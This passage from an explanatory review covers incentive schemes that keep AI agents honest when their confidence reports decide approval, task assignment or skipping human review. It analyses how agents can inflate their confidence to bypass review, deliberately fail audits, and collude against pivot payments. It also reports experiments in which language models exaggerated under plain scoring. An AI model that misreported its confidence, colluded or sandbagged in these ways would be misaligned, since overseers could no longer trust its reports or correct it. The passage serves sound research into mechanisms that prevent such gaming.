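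The agent now exaggerates by less than the 0.09 it needed under the cutoff, but more agents exaggerate. An agent with a belief of 0.75 had no reason to exaggerate when a report of 0.71 was enough to win, but it now reports 0.8125. A gentler slope reduces exaggeration but also makes approval depend less on the report. A steeper slope increases exaggeration, and if approval rises sharply above the agent's belief, the agent's best report can jump to the top of the rise, much as it would with a cutoff.

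Changing the scoring rule alters the size of the exaggeration. The logarithmic score pays ln r if the model succeeds and ln(1 − r) if it fails, so a model that claims certainty and fails loses without limit. When b is small relative to k, Lovén and colleagues find that the exaggeration is approximately

r − p ≈ b q′(r) p(1 − p) / k.

With the approval rule above, the exaggeration is about 0.029 for the agent with a belief of 0.62. This is less than half the exaggeration under the Brier score, mostly because the logarithmic score penalises the same error more heavily at the same k. More importantly, the exaggeration now depends on the belief. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, where the logarithmic penalty is steepest.

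The logarithmic score does not remove the cutoff problem either. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.62 lowers the agent's expected score by 0.0187, well below the benefit of 0.05. Deterring this misreport requires a k above 2.7 instead of 6.2. If the agent only needs to move from 0.70 to 0.71, k must be above 207.

### Why no score escapes

Every smooth, strictly proper score fails here for the same reason. The expected score peaks at the honest report, where its curve is flat, so a very small move away from honesty lowers it by almost nothing. If the approval rule has any slope there, a small move in the right direction brings a gain roughly proportional to its size. For a small enough move, the gain exceeds the loss, so the best report can't be the honest one. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smooth payment based on the report keeps the score strictly proper only if the payment is the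 same for every report. An approval rule that meets this condition ignores the report, for example by approving 30% of requests at random.

Under a cutoff, the task assignment changes only when a report crosses it, so agents just below the cutoff misreport while those far below it stay honest.

A penalty proportional to the distance between r and p would keep reports honest under a gradual rule with a slope below k/b, because even the smallest exaggeration would be penalized in proportion to its size. But the person setting the payment would have to know p, in which case she wouldn't need the report. A strictly proper score has to work from the outcome, and its expected penalty barely rises as r first moves away from p.

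If the exaggeration is predictable, the recipient may be able to correct for it. With the Brier score and a straight-line approval rule, agents exaggerate by the same amount except near the ends of the line, so she can recover their beliefs by subtracting a constant. With the logarithmic score, the correction depends on the report. In both cases she has to know b and k. If approval instead depends on a cutoff, no correction works, because agents with very different beliefs send the same report.

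### Useful, calibrated and autonomous

Lovén and colleagues extend the conflict to an agent that chooses what to do as well as what to report. They define three goals for the agent: on every task, it should choose the most useful action and report exactly what it believes, and it should always be able to act without waiting for a person's approval. They prove that no agent can fully achieve all three if its most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the approval bar.

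Suppose a coding agent may act alone if it reports at least 0.70. The most useful response to a bug is to rewrite a module, which the agent believes has a 0.62 chance of success. It could also add a small workaround, which is less useful but has a 0.90 chance. The agent has three options, each of which gives up one goal:

- It can propose the rewrite, report 0.62 and wait for a person. It is useful and calibrated, but it doesn't act alone.
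- It can propose the rewrite, report 0.70 and go ahead. It is useful and acts alone, but its report is false.
- It can add the workaround, report 0.90 and go ahead. It is calibrated and acts alone, but it hasn't done the most useful thing.

The theorem holds because the most useful action on a task like this one has a chance of success below the bar, so an honest report of that chance is also below the bar and does not get automatic approval. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the theorem also applies to an agent with no motive to exaggerate. The agent's incentives do affect which goal it gives up. If b > kd², an agent set on the rewrite does better by inflating its report than by waiting.

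The theorem rules out only achieving all three goals perfectly. If 5% of tasks fall below the bar, a useful and honest agent can still act alone on the other 95%. Lovén and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off, not a catastrophic failure.

How much the conflict matters therefore depends on how many tasks fall below the bar. Lovén and colleagues estimated the success rates of three small open-weight models on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, half of them deliberately hard. Depending on the model, 61 to 88 of the tasks fell below a bar of 0.7. Stronger models would do better on these tasks, but people give stronger models harder work. The conflict disappears if someone screens out every task the agent is likely to fail, or if the user approves everything.

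The theorem also requires calibration on every task, and it would not hold if calibration on average were enough. The earlier agent reports 0.6 on every task, although its chance of success is 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the rest. If the bar is 0.6, it can choose the most useful action every time, always act alone and still be calibrated on average. But half of the time it would be acting alone on a task it will probably fail, which the bar was supposed to prevent. A system that makes a separate decision about each task therefore needs reports that are calibrated on every task.

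The third option in the coding example also assumes that a reliable alternative exists. If the agent can't find an action with at least a 0.70 chance of success, it can only decline the task, which Lovén and colleagues don't count as acting autonomously.

### How good screening creates the distortion

The argument so far takes the approval rule as fixed, so a better rule might still avoid the problem. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) let the principal, the person granting approval, choose the rule that serves her best. They find that this rule makes honest reporting a losing strategy for some agents.

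Suppose a successful action is worth $300 to her, a failed one costs her $700, and refusing approval gains or loses her nothing. She breaks even when the chance of success is 0.70, since 0.70 × 300 = 0.30 × 700. She wants to approve every agent that believes its chance of success is above 0.70 and refuse every agent that believes it is below.

A straight-line rule distorts reports in the most manageable way, but it screens requests badly. Suppose she approves each request with a probability equal to the report. With b = 0.05, k = 1 and a Brier score, an agent with a belief of 0.40 reports 0.425, so she approves its request 42.5% of the time and loses an average of $300 per approval. An agent with a belief of 0.90 reports 0.925, so she rejects its request 7.5% of the time, although approving it would gain her $200 on average.

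No other straight line works. To refuse every agent below 0.70, she must never approve a report below 0.70. If such a report had any chance of approval, agents with beliefs near it would send it and sometimes be approved. But a straight line that stays at zero up to 0.70 is zero everywhere, so it would approve nobody. Her rule therefore has to bend or jump somewhere above the break-even point, which gives agents between that point and full approval a reason to exaggerate.

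In practice, people do build systems in which the report also assigns the task. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes AI agents whose answers skip human review if their confidence is above a threshold. The designer sets the threshold according to how accurate the unreviewed answers must be. This is a sensible way to screen answers, but if an agent can choose what confidence to report and gains from avoiding review, the threshold also rewards it for exaggerating.

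The principal can still make the right decisions if she raises the threshold for assigning the task to allow for the exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma show that this works as long as the benefit isn't too large relative to the score weight. With a Brier score and a break-even point of 0.70, b/k can be at most 0.30² = 0.09, so the example's 0.05 is within the limit. Above the limit, some agents she should refuse would gain by claiming certainty.

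But correct decisions don't make the reports accurate. Under every rule that screens perfectly, agents with beliefs between the break-even point and the raised bar all send the same report. This does no harm if nobody uses the report after the approval decision, but it matters when a doctor reads a triage score to decide how to treat a patient, or an insurer uses a reported risk to set a premium. It also matters when someone averages several agents' forecasts, because averaging doesn't remove an exaggeration they all share.

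Under the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, any outcome a set of rules can produce is also achievable under rules that make honesty optimal. Lovén and Tarkoma accept that the principle applies here, so honest reports and good decisions can be compatible. But the honest version needs a charge of exactly b each time the agent gets approval, in addition to an approval rule and an accuracy score. A principal who can't impose that charge has to choose between honest reports and good screening.

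## Paying back the gain from being chosen

In 2011, Boutilier described a compensation rule for decision makers who consult a self-interested expert. The decision maker pays the expert a strictly proper score minus whatever the resulting decision is worth to the expert.

### How the deduction works

Suppose a platform assigns tasks and uses a Brier score with weight k. An agent that doesn't get the task receives k[1 − (r − y)²]. An agent that does get it receives

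k[1 − (r − y)²] − b.

But getting the task also brings the agent the benefit b, which cancels the deduction. Its net payoff is therefore k[1 − (r − y)²] whether or not it gets the task. This is an ordinary strictly proper score, so the honest report is again the only best one. Exaggerating by d still lowers the agent's expected payoff by kd², and the agent no longer gains from being chosen.

In the running example, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.62 raises the agent's expected payoff by 0.05 − 0.0081 = 0.0419 under plain scoring. Once the platform deducts the 0.05 gain from being chosen, the exaggeration lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.0081. The agent therefore does best by reporting 0.62, and the task goes to the rival with the 0.70 chance.

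The deduction can also depend on the outcome. If an agent gains 0.08 from completing a task and nothing from failing, the platform deducts 0.08 only after a success.

Boutilier arrived at this rule from a more generous one. In the example, a chief strategy officer asks a division head how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high. The division head gains influence if the company develops the product. The generous rule makes up her loss whenever her forecast leads to a decision she likes less. This removes her reason to lie, but many forecasts then leave her equally well off, so she has no reason to prefer giving the exact probability. Boutilier shows that the decision maker only has to take away the gain from misreporting. He also shows that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the decision's value to the forecaster.

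Lovén and Tarkoma prove the same for approval rules, but their main analysis assumes that the principal can't impose the deduction, because a payment may not be able to offset an agent's stake in a decision. Whether it can depends on where the benefit comes from. Zhou and colleagues have in mind benefits that the platform itself hands out, such as a quota of queries or an internal reward for being selected, and the platform can subtract those.

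The agent doesn't need to know the cutoff in advance. The platform can announce the score and promise to deduct the value of whatever decision it makes. This suits a competition between agents, where the cutoff is a rival's report.

An agent might still refuse to report if it expects to get the task anyway and keep b without a deduction. To prevent this, Boutilier requires the expected score for an honest report to be at least as large as the value of the agent's favourite decision. With k = 1, the lowest expected Brier score is 0.75, for an agent with a belief of 0.5, so a benefit of 0.05 meets the condition. With k = 0.05, the lowest is 0.0375, which is less than the benefit, so some agents would do better by staying silent. The platform could then require a report or add a fixed sum to every payment, which leaves the incentive for honesty unchanged.

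### Charging for a displaced rival

Compensated scoring leaves the agent with no stake in who gets the task. An agent whose belief is 0.01 below the cutoff loses only 0.0001 by exaggerating enough to cross it, so a small mistake in working out its payoff could lead it to take a task from a better agent. Zhou and colleagues' Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, published in October 2026, adds a penalty for doing so. An agent's payment has four parts:

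- The platform deducts the benefit b if it chooses the agent.
- It credits the agent with 1 if it chooses the agent and an audit finds that the agent succeeded.
- It charges the agent for what its selection costs the others, as measured by their reports. When there is one task, the charge for the winner is the highest report among its rivals.
- It pays every agent a Brier score with weight k, including agents it did not choose.

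If the platform audits only some attempts, it scales up the payments that depend on audits to keep their average the same, which makes individual payments more variable.

With a rival at 0.70, the credit and the charge turn winning into a bet. The winner gains 0.30 if it succeeds and loses 0.70 if it fails, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of success. An agent with a belief of 0.75 expects to gain 0.05. The agent with a belief of 0.62 expects to lose 0.08, plus the 0.0081 it loses in accuracy by exaggerating.

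| Payment | Expected payoff from reporting 0.62 | Expected payoff from reporting 0.71 | Gain from exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scoring | 0.7644 | 0.8063 | +0.0419 |
| Compensated scoring | 0.7644 | 0.7563 | −0.0081 |
| Pivot scheme | 0.7644 | 0.6763 | −0.0881 |

The charge comes from auction theory, where a pivot payment makes each bidder pay for the loss its presence causes the others. Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, show why the usual version fails when only the agent knows its chance of success. That version would pay the winner its own reported probability minus the runner-up's, so every agent would report 1. They replace the winner's reported probability with the actual result, as Zhou and colleagues do. They also point out that the winner's payment must sometimes be negative, because if losers get nothing and the winner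 never has to pay, every agent will claim certainty to win.

### Why honesty is the unique best report

The proof for the pivot scheme covers any number of agents and places. Take the other agents' reports as fixed. The platform chooses the assignment with the highest total of reports, counting only the agents it selects. After the deduction cancels b, the agent's expected payoff from an assignment has three parts:

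1. its own belief p, if the platform selects it
2. plus the reports of the other selected agents
3. minus the highest total the others could reach without it.

The agent's report can't change the last part, so the agent does best when the sum of the other two parts is largest. If it reports p, the platform maximises that sum. No other report can lead to a better assignment for the agent.

The Brier score breaks ties between reports that lead to the same assignment. Any report r other than p loses at least k(r − p)², so p is the unique best report, whether or not the other agents are honest.

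Without the Brier score, the platform would still choose the right agents but wouldn't learn their probabilities. In one case that Zhou and colleagues simulated, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could have reported anything from 0.01 to 0.36 for the same expected payoff.

Every honest payment rule is a proper score minus b, so the pivot scheme must have this form too. Its credit and charge together act as a proper score with a sharp bend at the cutoff. An agent that misreports to cross the cutoff therefore loses an amount roughly proportional to its distance from the cutoff, rather than to the square of that distance. For an agent 0.01 below its rival, the loss is about 0.01, a hundred times the loss under compensated scoring. Zhou and colleagues credit Boutilier with achieving exact truthfulness and present this larger penalty as their own contribution.

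### What language models did with a payoff calculator

Zhou and colleagues tested the schemes on their web-search task, where six agents compete for two places. Two agents ran on each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model saw its own initial confidence, the other agents' reports and a description of the payment. The models could also call the tool that listed expected payoffs, and they did so in every run. The tool didn't mark the highest payoff, and each model chose its own report.

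The benefit b and the score weight k were both 1. This makes the test very hard for plain scoring, because b > kd² for every exaggeration d smaller than 1, so crossing the cutoff brings a net gain from almost any distance.

| Result on 200 queries | Plain scoring | Compensated scoring | Pivot scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that moved above it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
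| Queries with the same assignment as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Average Brier loss | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Reports with the highest available payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Both schemes removed nearly all of the exaggeration. Compensated scoring brought reports closer to beliefs than the pivot scheme did, and it produced the honest assignment more often, by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5), a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The pivot scheme had fewer cutoff crossings, but both rates are so low that the difference may not mean much.

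The scheme with fewer crossings also had fewer matching assignments. This can happen because a match requires the same two agents in the same order, so two selected agents can swap places and break the match without any agent crossing the cutoff. The models also found the best report less often under the pivot scheme. Its payoffs depend on the other agents' reports as well as the agent's own, which probably makes the list harder to read.

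The pivot scheme's lower Brier loss is weak evidence that it made the models more honest. In Zhou and colleagues' replay of the same task, the models' original beliefs had an average loss of 0.414. Reports under the pivot scheme had a loss of 0.403, so some of them seem to have departed from those beliefs in a direction that happened to be right.

These results show that a model will usually report its belief when it can see that doing so gives it the highest payoff. A real system could supply the same tool for listing payoffs, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test either scheme without that tool. A model that reads only a description of the deduction might not work out that exaggerating no longer raises its payoff.

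### What an exact optimiser did

Zhou and colleagues also ran the schemes with an optimising program choosing the reports, as in the replays described earlier. This checks the design of the payments but not how a language model would behave.

On the web-search task, the average distance between report and belief was 0.354 under plain scoring, and the assignment never matched the honest one. The pivot scheme reduced the distance to 0.001 and matched the honest assignment on 99.2% of queries. Search result quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.328 to 0.452, almost the same as the 0.453 from honest beliefs. On the database faults, the pivot scheme restored the rate of successful diagnosis to 90.7%, the same as with honest reports.

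Compensated scoring did as well when the program calculated payoffs exactly. In a comparison where the agent could always report its exact belief, both schemes matched the honest assignment every time.

The schemes differed when the program made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The resulting reports changed the assignment in 18.6% of cases under compensated scoring and 11.2% under the pivot scheme.

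The pivot scheme's advantage doesn't come only from larger payments. Raising the score weight in compensated scoring to 1.43 gave its payoffs the same range as the pivot scheme's, but its error rate was still 17.2%. Compensated scoring caught up only at a weight of about 8, which makes the payment variance from scoring 64 times as large.

The pivot scheme did better in the simulation, but the language models matched the honest assignment more often under compensated scoring. One likely reason is that the simulation gave both schemes errors of the same size, whereas the language models made fewer errors with compensated scoring's simpler payoffs. The choice between the schemes matters most for a model that has to estimate its payoffs roughly, and Zhou and colleagues have no results for that case.

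### When the platform misjudges the benefit

Both schemes depend on deducting the right amount. If the platform deducts too little, the agent keeps the rest as a smaller selection benefit. Under compensated scoring, an agent then exaggerates when its distance to the lowest winning report is less than

√(leftover benefit / k).

Suppose the task is worth 0.05 to the agent in the running example, but the platform deducts 0.04. With k = 1, the remaining 0.01 makes exaggeration profitable for an agent within 0.1 of the cutoff. This agent needs to exaggerate by only 0.09, so it still gains 0.01 − 0.0081 = 0.0019 by reporting 0.71 and taking the task.

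Deducting too much instead encourages agents to underreport. If the platform deducts 0.06, getting the task lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01. An agent with a belief of 0.75 can avoid this by reporting 0.70, which reduces its payoff for accuracy by only 0.0025, and the platform then loses its best agent for the task.

Boutilier shows that an expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting if the decision maker knows the value of each decision to the expert to within a range of width δ. The decision maker might underestimate the value of one decision by up to δ and overestimate the value of another by up to δ. If the decision maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the lower end, the limit is δ.

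The corresponding limits on how far the report can move from the belief are √(4δ/m) and √(2δ/m), where m measures how sharply the expected score for an honest report curves as the belief changes. For a Brier score, m equals 2k. With δ = 0.01 and k = 1, the report can differ from the belief by at most 0.14 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

The decision maker's own loss is limited too. A small misreport changes her decision only near a cutoff, where the options are almost equally good for her. In the running example, a leftover benefit of 0.01 means that the chosen agent's chance of success is at most 0.1 below its honest rival's. Raising k to 100 lowers this limit to 0.01. Without any deduction, the same limit requires k = 500, so deducting even an estimate of b that is wrong by a fifth achieves it with a fifth of the k.

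Boutilier also suggests making the score curve more sharply near the cutoff, where misreports do harm, and less sharply elsewhere. The bend in the pivot scheme has this effect. With a leftover benefit of 0.01 and k = 1, only agents within about 0.01 of the rival's report gain by exaggerating, compared with 0.1 under compensated scoring. The improvement is this large partly because the credit for success is 1, or 20 times the selection benefit in the example. But Zhou and colleagues prove that any leftover benefit, however small, still lets an agent close enough to the cutoff gain by exaggerating.

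They also found that, with the exact optimiser, a 5% error in the benefit cut the rate of matching assignments from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring and to 46.5% under the pivot scheme. A real platform could easily make an error of that size. Much of the fall is due to the size of the benefit. With b = 1, a 5% error leaves a gain of 0.05, enough to make exaggeration profitable within 0.22 of the cutoff under compensated scoring. With b = 0.05, the same percentage error leaves a gain of 0.0025, and exaggeration is profitable only within 0.05 of the cutoff. A platform that can't measure a benefit precisely should therefore try to keep it small.

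### Can the platform know the benefit?

Boutilier argues that a decision maker usually has some idea of the expert's stake. For example, a chief strategy officer would almost always have some idea of what a division head stood to gain from a new product. So would a platform that hands out the benefit itself. A developer who suspects that a model acquired a goal in training is much less likely to know what the model stands to gain.

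Asking the agent how much it benefits doesn't solve this, because if the platform deducts whatever the agent admits to, the agent has a reason to admit to less. Boutilier mentions preliminary work with the economist and computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that, if the decision maker always picks the best option, no payment can generally elicit both an honest forecast and an honest statement of the stake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that pivot payments can't guarantee honesty from language models, because a model can rank the same outcomes differently under different prompts.

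### Gains the payments don't cover

A benefit from outside the platform has the same effect as an error in the deduction. If a third party rewards an agent with 0.03 for getting a task without the platform knowing, then under compensated scoring with k = 1, the agent gains by exaggerating when it is within 0.17 of the cutoff.

Future gains are harder to deduct because their value changes. Zhou and colleagues assume that an agent cares only about its payoff in the current round. In the two-round game of Arghal and colleagues, the value to the agent of the user's trust in the second round depends on her beliefs about its honesty and ability. The platform would have to estimate those beliefs to know how much to deduct. The direction of the correction can also change, because a low report sometimes builds more trust than a high one.

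Agents can also cooperate against the pivot scheme, because the winner's charge depends on its rivals' reports. Suppose the agent with a belief of 0.62 reports 0.12 to help the rival with a belief of 0.70. The rival wins the task either way, but its charge falls by 0.50, from 0.62 to 0.12. When k = 1, the first agent loses 0.50² = 0.25 in accuracy score. Together they gain 0.25, and the platform receives a badly wrong report. This could matter if several agents run on copies of one model and share goals. Compensated scoring doesn't have this weakness, because an agent's net payoff depends only on its own report and outcome.

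Neither guarantee covers how hard the agent tries. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the agent's documents were frozen, so it couldn't change its chance of success, but in ordinary use an agent can. Under compensated scoring with k = 1, an agent that believes it has a 0.75 chance of success expects a net payoff of 0.8125 if it reports honestly and makes a real attempt. If it reports 0 and fails the audit on purpose, it receives 1. The deduction removes the agent's reason to want the task, and the score rewards it for making its result predictable, even by failing.

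The pivot scheme's credit for success helps, but not enough at this score weight. With a rival at 0.70, an honest attempt has an expected value of 0.8625 for the same agent, still less than the 1 from failing on purpose. With k = 0.1, trying is better, with an expected value of about 0.131 compared with 0.1 for failing on purpose.

Porter and colleagues avoid the problem by using no accuracy score. In their scheme, an agent gains from deliberate failure only if the attempt costs more than it is worth, and the platform wouldn't assign such a task if the reports were honest. A pivot scheme with a small score weight keeps most of this incentive to try and makes the honest probability the unique best report. It also stays mostly protected against a misjudged benefit, because the charge for displacing a rival doesn't depend on k.

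## Changing the rule that assigns tasks

A principal who can't deduct the selection benefit from an agent's payment can still change how she makes the decision. If she can predict how much the agent will exaggerate, she can raise the approval bar to compensate. Choosing partly at random solves a different problem. She normally sees a result only for the option she chose, so a false report about any other option goes untested. Random choice gives those other options a chance of being tested.

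### Raising the approval bar

The principal in the earlier example gains $300 from a successful action and loses $700 from a failed one, so she wants to approve agents with beliefs above 0.70. If she approves every report of 0.70 or more, and b = 0.05 and k = 1, agents with beliefs as low as 0.476 will exaggerate enough to get approval. Lovén and Tarkoma raise the bar until an agent exactly at the break-even point gains nothing by reaching it. Under a Brier score, that agent pays k(bar − 0.70)² to gain b. The two are equal when

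bar = break-even point + √(b/k) = 0.70 + 0.224 = 0.924.

An agent with a belief of 0.75 loses 0.030 by reporting 0.924. That is less than the 0.05 it gains from approval, so it exaggerates and the principal approves it. An agent with a belief of 0.62 would lose 0.092, so it reports 0.62 and the principal refuses it. An agent with a belief of 0.95 gets approval by reporting honestly. The principal makes the same decisions as if she knew every agent's belief, even though all agents with beliefs between 0.70 and 0.924 report 0.924.

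The bar depends only on the scoring rule, her break-even point and b/k, so she doesn't need to know how many agents are good or bad. In standard auction theory, by contrast, a seller needs to know the distribution of bidders' valuations to set the best minimum price.

The square-root formula is specific to the Brier score. For another score, the principal must find the report at which the break-even agent's expected loss equals b/k. With the logarithmic score and the same numbers, the bar is 0.829. If she used the Brier bar of 0.924 instead, she would wrongly refuse agents with beliefs between 0.70 and about 0.83.

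The method also needs a fixed break-even point, so it doesn't carry over directly to the competition between two agents, where the cutoff is the rival's report and the rival may be exaggerating too.

### When the bar fails

With a Brier score, raising the approval threshold works only up to the earlier limit of b/k = 0.09. If b/k is 0.16, every agent with a belief of 0.60 or more will claim certainty, even when the principal approves only agents that make that report.

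Lovén and Tarkoma show that she can still separate the agents by approving only some claims of certainty. If she approves 56% of them (0.09 / 0.16), an agent with a belief of 0.70 expects to gain just enough to offset its loss in accuracy. Agents above 0.70 claim certainty and agents below it stay honest. This is the best rule that refuses nearly every agent below the break-even point, but it also turns away 44% of the good requests. If every belief from 0 to 1 is equally common, she gains about $25 per request this way, compared with $40 if she approves every claim of certainty and accepts the bad ones.

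The logarithmic score avoids the limit because falsely claiming certainty has an infinite expected loss. When b/k is 0.16, the bar is about 0.90.

The principal can also set the bar in the wrong place, because she has to know b/k to set it. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that b/k is a property of the agent's training, not something she chooses. If she sets the bar at 0.924 for a benefit of 0.05, but the benefit is really 0.08, agents with beliefs of about 0.64 or higher get through. An agent at 0.64 loses her an average of $60 per approval.

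This mistake costs her fairly little, because the agents it lets in are close to the break-even point. If all beliefs are equally common, perfect decisions would gain her $45 per request, and the misplaced bar loses less than $2 of that. Leaving the bar at 0.70 would have lost $40. A rough estimate of b is therefore much better than ignoring b, at least when agents' beliefs don't cluster just below 0.70.

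A single bar can also fail when b is known. Lovén and colleagues note that agents stop exaggerating at different points if some tasks are worth more to them than others. Suppose approval is worth 0.05 on some tasks and 0.02 on others. A bar of 0.924 is right for the more valuable tasks, but on the less valuable ones it refuses agents with beliefs between 0.70 and 0.78. A bar of 0.841 is right for the less valuable tasks, but on the more valuable ones it approves agents with beliefs as low as 0.62. The principal needs a separate bar for each kind of task and must be able to tell the kinds apart.

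The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't change its plan to get approval. In the earlier coding example, suppose the rewrite has a 0.75 chance of success and the workaround a 0.90 chance. The agent loses 0.030 by reporting 0.924 for the rewrite, but only 0.0006 by reporting it for the workaround. If approval is worth the same to the agent for both plans, it will propose the workaround. A higher bar for approval can therefore get the principal work that is more reliable but less useful to her.

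### How steep the rule has to be

A hard bar can approve a report of 0.93 and reject one of 0.92, which is difficult to apply in practice. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore ask whether approval can rise gradually instead, and find that it can if the rise is steep enough.

One rule that works refuses every report below 0.70 and approves every report above 0.924. Between them, it approves a report r with probability

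q(r) = (r − 0.70)² / 0.05.

With b = 0.05 and k = 1, the part of an agent's expected payoff that depends on its report is then

(r − 0.70)² − (r − p)² = 2(p − 0.70)r + a term that doesn't contain r.

If p is above 0.70, the payoff rises with r up to 0.924. If p is below 0.70, the payoff falls as r rises, so the agent gains nothing by entering this range and reports honestly. The principal gets the same decisions as with the hard bar.

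A straight line can also work. An agent just above the break-even point has to exaggerate by 0.224 to reach full approval, and a straight line makes it exaggerate by b × slope / 2k, so the slope must be at least

2 / √(b/k) = 8.94.

Approval can therefore rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.812 to 1 at a report of 0.924. A steeper line that reaches 1 at a report of 0.924 also works.

If the line still ends at 0.924 but instead has a slope of only 5, an agent with a belief of 0.72 reports 0.845 and gets approval 61% of the time. An agent with a belief of 0.68 reports 0.805 and gets approval 41% of the time. The principal now refuses some agents she should approve and approves some she should refuse.

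When the slope is slightly too gentle, the best available rule loses her very little. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a slope that is 2% too gentle causes about an eighth as much loss as one that is 4% too gentle. A small shortfall affects few agents and changes their chances of approval only a little. Those agents are also close to the break-even point, where mistakes do little harm.

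The rule needs a sharp corner where approval reaches 1. If it levels off smoothly, an agent near the top can lower its report slightly and gain more in accuracy than it loses in approval. A smooth rule can come as close to perfect decisions as the principal likes, but it can't reach them when the bar is below 1.

Reducing the benefit shrinks the exaggeration but requires a steeper rule. If b/k falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the bar drops from 0.924 to 0.80, but the slope must be at least 20, which means approval goes from 0 to 1 within five percentage points. The logarithmic score can also require a steeper rule than the Brier score. At b/k = 0.05, its minimum slope is about 18, twice the Brier score's.

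### The option nobody tries

All of these rules deal with an agent that wants approval. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm identified a problem that affects even an expert with no stake in the decision. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011), Chen and Kash extended that analysis to a wide range of decision rules, which turn reports into a choice.

Suppose an agent knows two methods for fixing a software bug. It believes method A has a 0.6 chance of success and method B a 0.1 chance. The platform uses whichever method the agent reports as more likely to succeed, and rewards the agent according to the Brier score of its report on that method. The agent doesn't care which method the platform uses, so b = 0.

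If the agent reports honestly, the platform uses A and the agent's expected score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, the platform uses B and the expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. Lying raises the expected score because B's failure is easier to predict than A's result, but it lowers the chance of fixing the bug from 60% to 10%. Because the platform never tries A, it has no result to check the false report against.

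Othman and Sandholm found a payment that prevents this particular lie. With the Brier score used here, it amounts to deducting 1 whenever the chosen method fails. An honest report on a method with success probability p then has an expected payment of p², which is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B. The agent's expected payment is therefore higher if the platform uses the better method, and highest if the agent reports that method's probability accurately.

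But the agent can still report anything below 0.60 for B without affecting its payment. This is harmless if the platform only wants to fix this bug, but it matters if the platform plans to use the report on B later, for example on a task where A isn't available. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the platform chooses a single option with certainty, no payment rule can make reporting honestly on every option strictly better for the agent than any other report.

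The problem is worse in a decision market. Robin Hanson proposed these markets in 1999 to combine several experts' forecasts of what would happen under each option. Experts take turns changing a public forecast, and each is paid according to how much their change improves the forecast's accuracy. The decision maker then picks an option, and the forecasts for the other options aren't scored.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind can't make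 a profit, the company chooses solar, which she believes is worse, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Trying every option

Chen and Kash fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and adjusting the payment for that chance. In a simple version, the platform divides the score for the option it tries by the probability of choosing that option.

Suppose the platform uses the higher-rated method 90% of the time and the other method 10% of the time. With honest reports, the agent's expected payment is

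0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67.

The selection probabilities cancel, so the agent's expected payment is the same as if the platform tested both methods every time. Reporting A at 0.05 no longer helps the agent, because it adds 0.55² = 0.3025 to the expected loss on A whichever method the platform favours.

| Decision rule and payment | Honest reports (A 0.60, B 0.10) | False report on A (A 0.05, B 0.10) |
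|---|---|---|
| Always use the higher-rated method; Brier score | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Always use the higher-rated method; Brier score minus 1 after a failure | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Use the higher-rated method 90% of the time; Brier score | 0.775 | 0.865 |
| Use the higher-rated method 90% of the time; Brier score divided by the probability of choosing the method | 1.67 | 1.37 |

Randomising without the division leaves the lie profitable, because the platform would test the false report on A only 10% of the time.

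The same fix works in a decision market if the division uses the probabilities used to make the final choice. In the energy example, the expert would expect 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast whichever option the company favours, and claiming that wind can't make a profit would cost her 0.32. The guarantee assumes that she cares only about her payment for the current forecast. An expert who can trade again may still gain by misleading others and correcting them later.

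Chen and Kash warn that a poorly matched score can make a random market worse. In one of their examples, the market gives two options success chances of 0.8 and 0.7. The next trader agrees with these forecasts but does best by changing both to 0.75, which erases the information about which option is better. Later traders paid under the same rule have no reason to change them back.

### What randomising costs

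The decision maker must sometimes use an option she believes is worse. In the software example, using B 10% of the time lowers the chance of fixing the bug from 60% to 55%. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, a random rule can come close to always choosing the best option by giving good options a high probability. If the platform used B only 1% of the time, the chance would be 59.5%.

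But the platform would then have to multiply the score for B by 100. A score of 0.99 would become a payment of 99, and the agent's pay on any one task would depend mostly on whether the platform happened to try B. The guarantee assumes the agent cares only about its average payment, so an agent that dislikes risk might not report honestly.

The decision maker also has to follow the lottery when it picks a bad option. If agents expect her to override it, they have little reason to report accurately on options she won't use. This requirement makes the method hard to accept for a medical decision or a lane change. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead proposes having experts forecast a proxy, so the decision maker doesn't need to randomise.

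For much AI work, a platform can use audits instead. It applies the better method to the real software and occasionally tests the other on a copy, dividing that test's score by the probability of running it. This gives the same incentive for honesty without ever using the worse method on the real task. It doesn't work for actions whose effects a test can't reproduce, such as sending an email to a customer.

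### Why randomising doesn't remove a selection benefit

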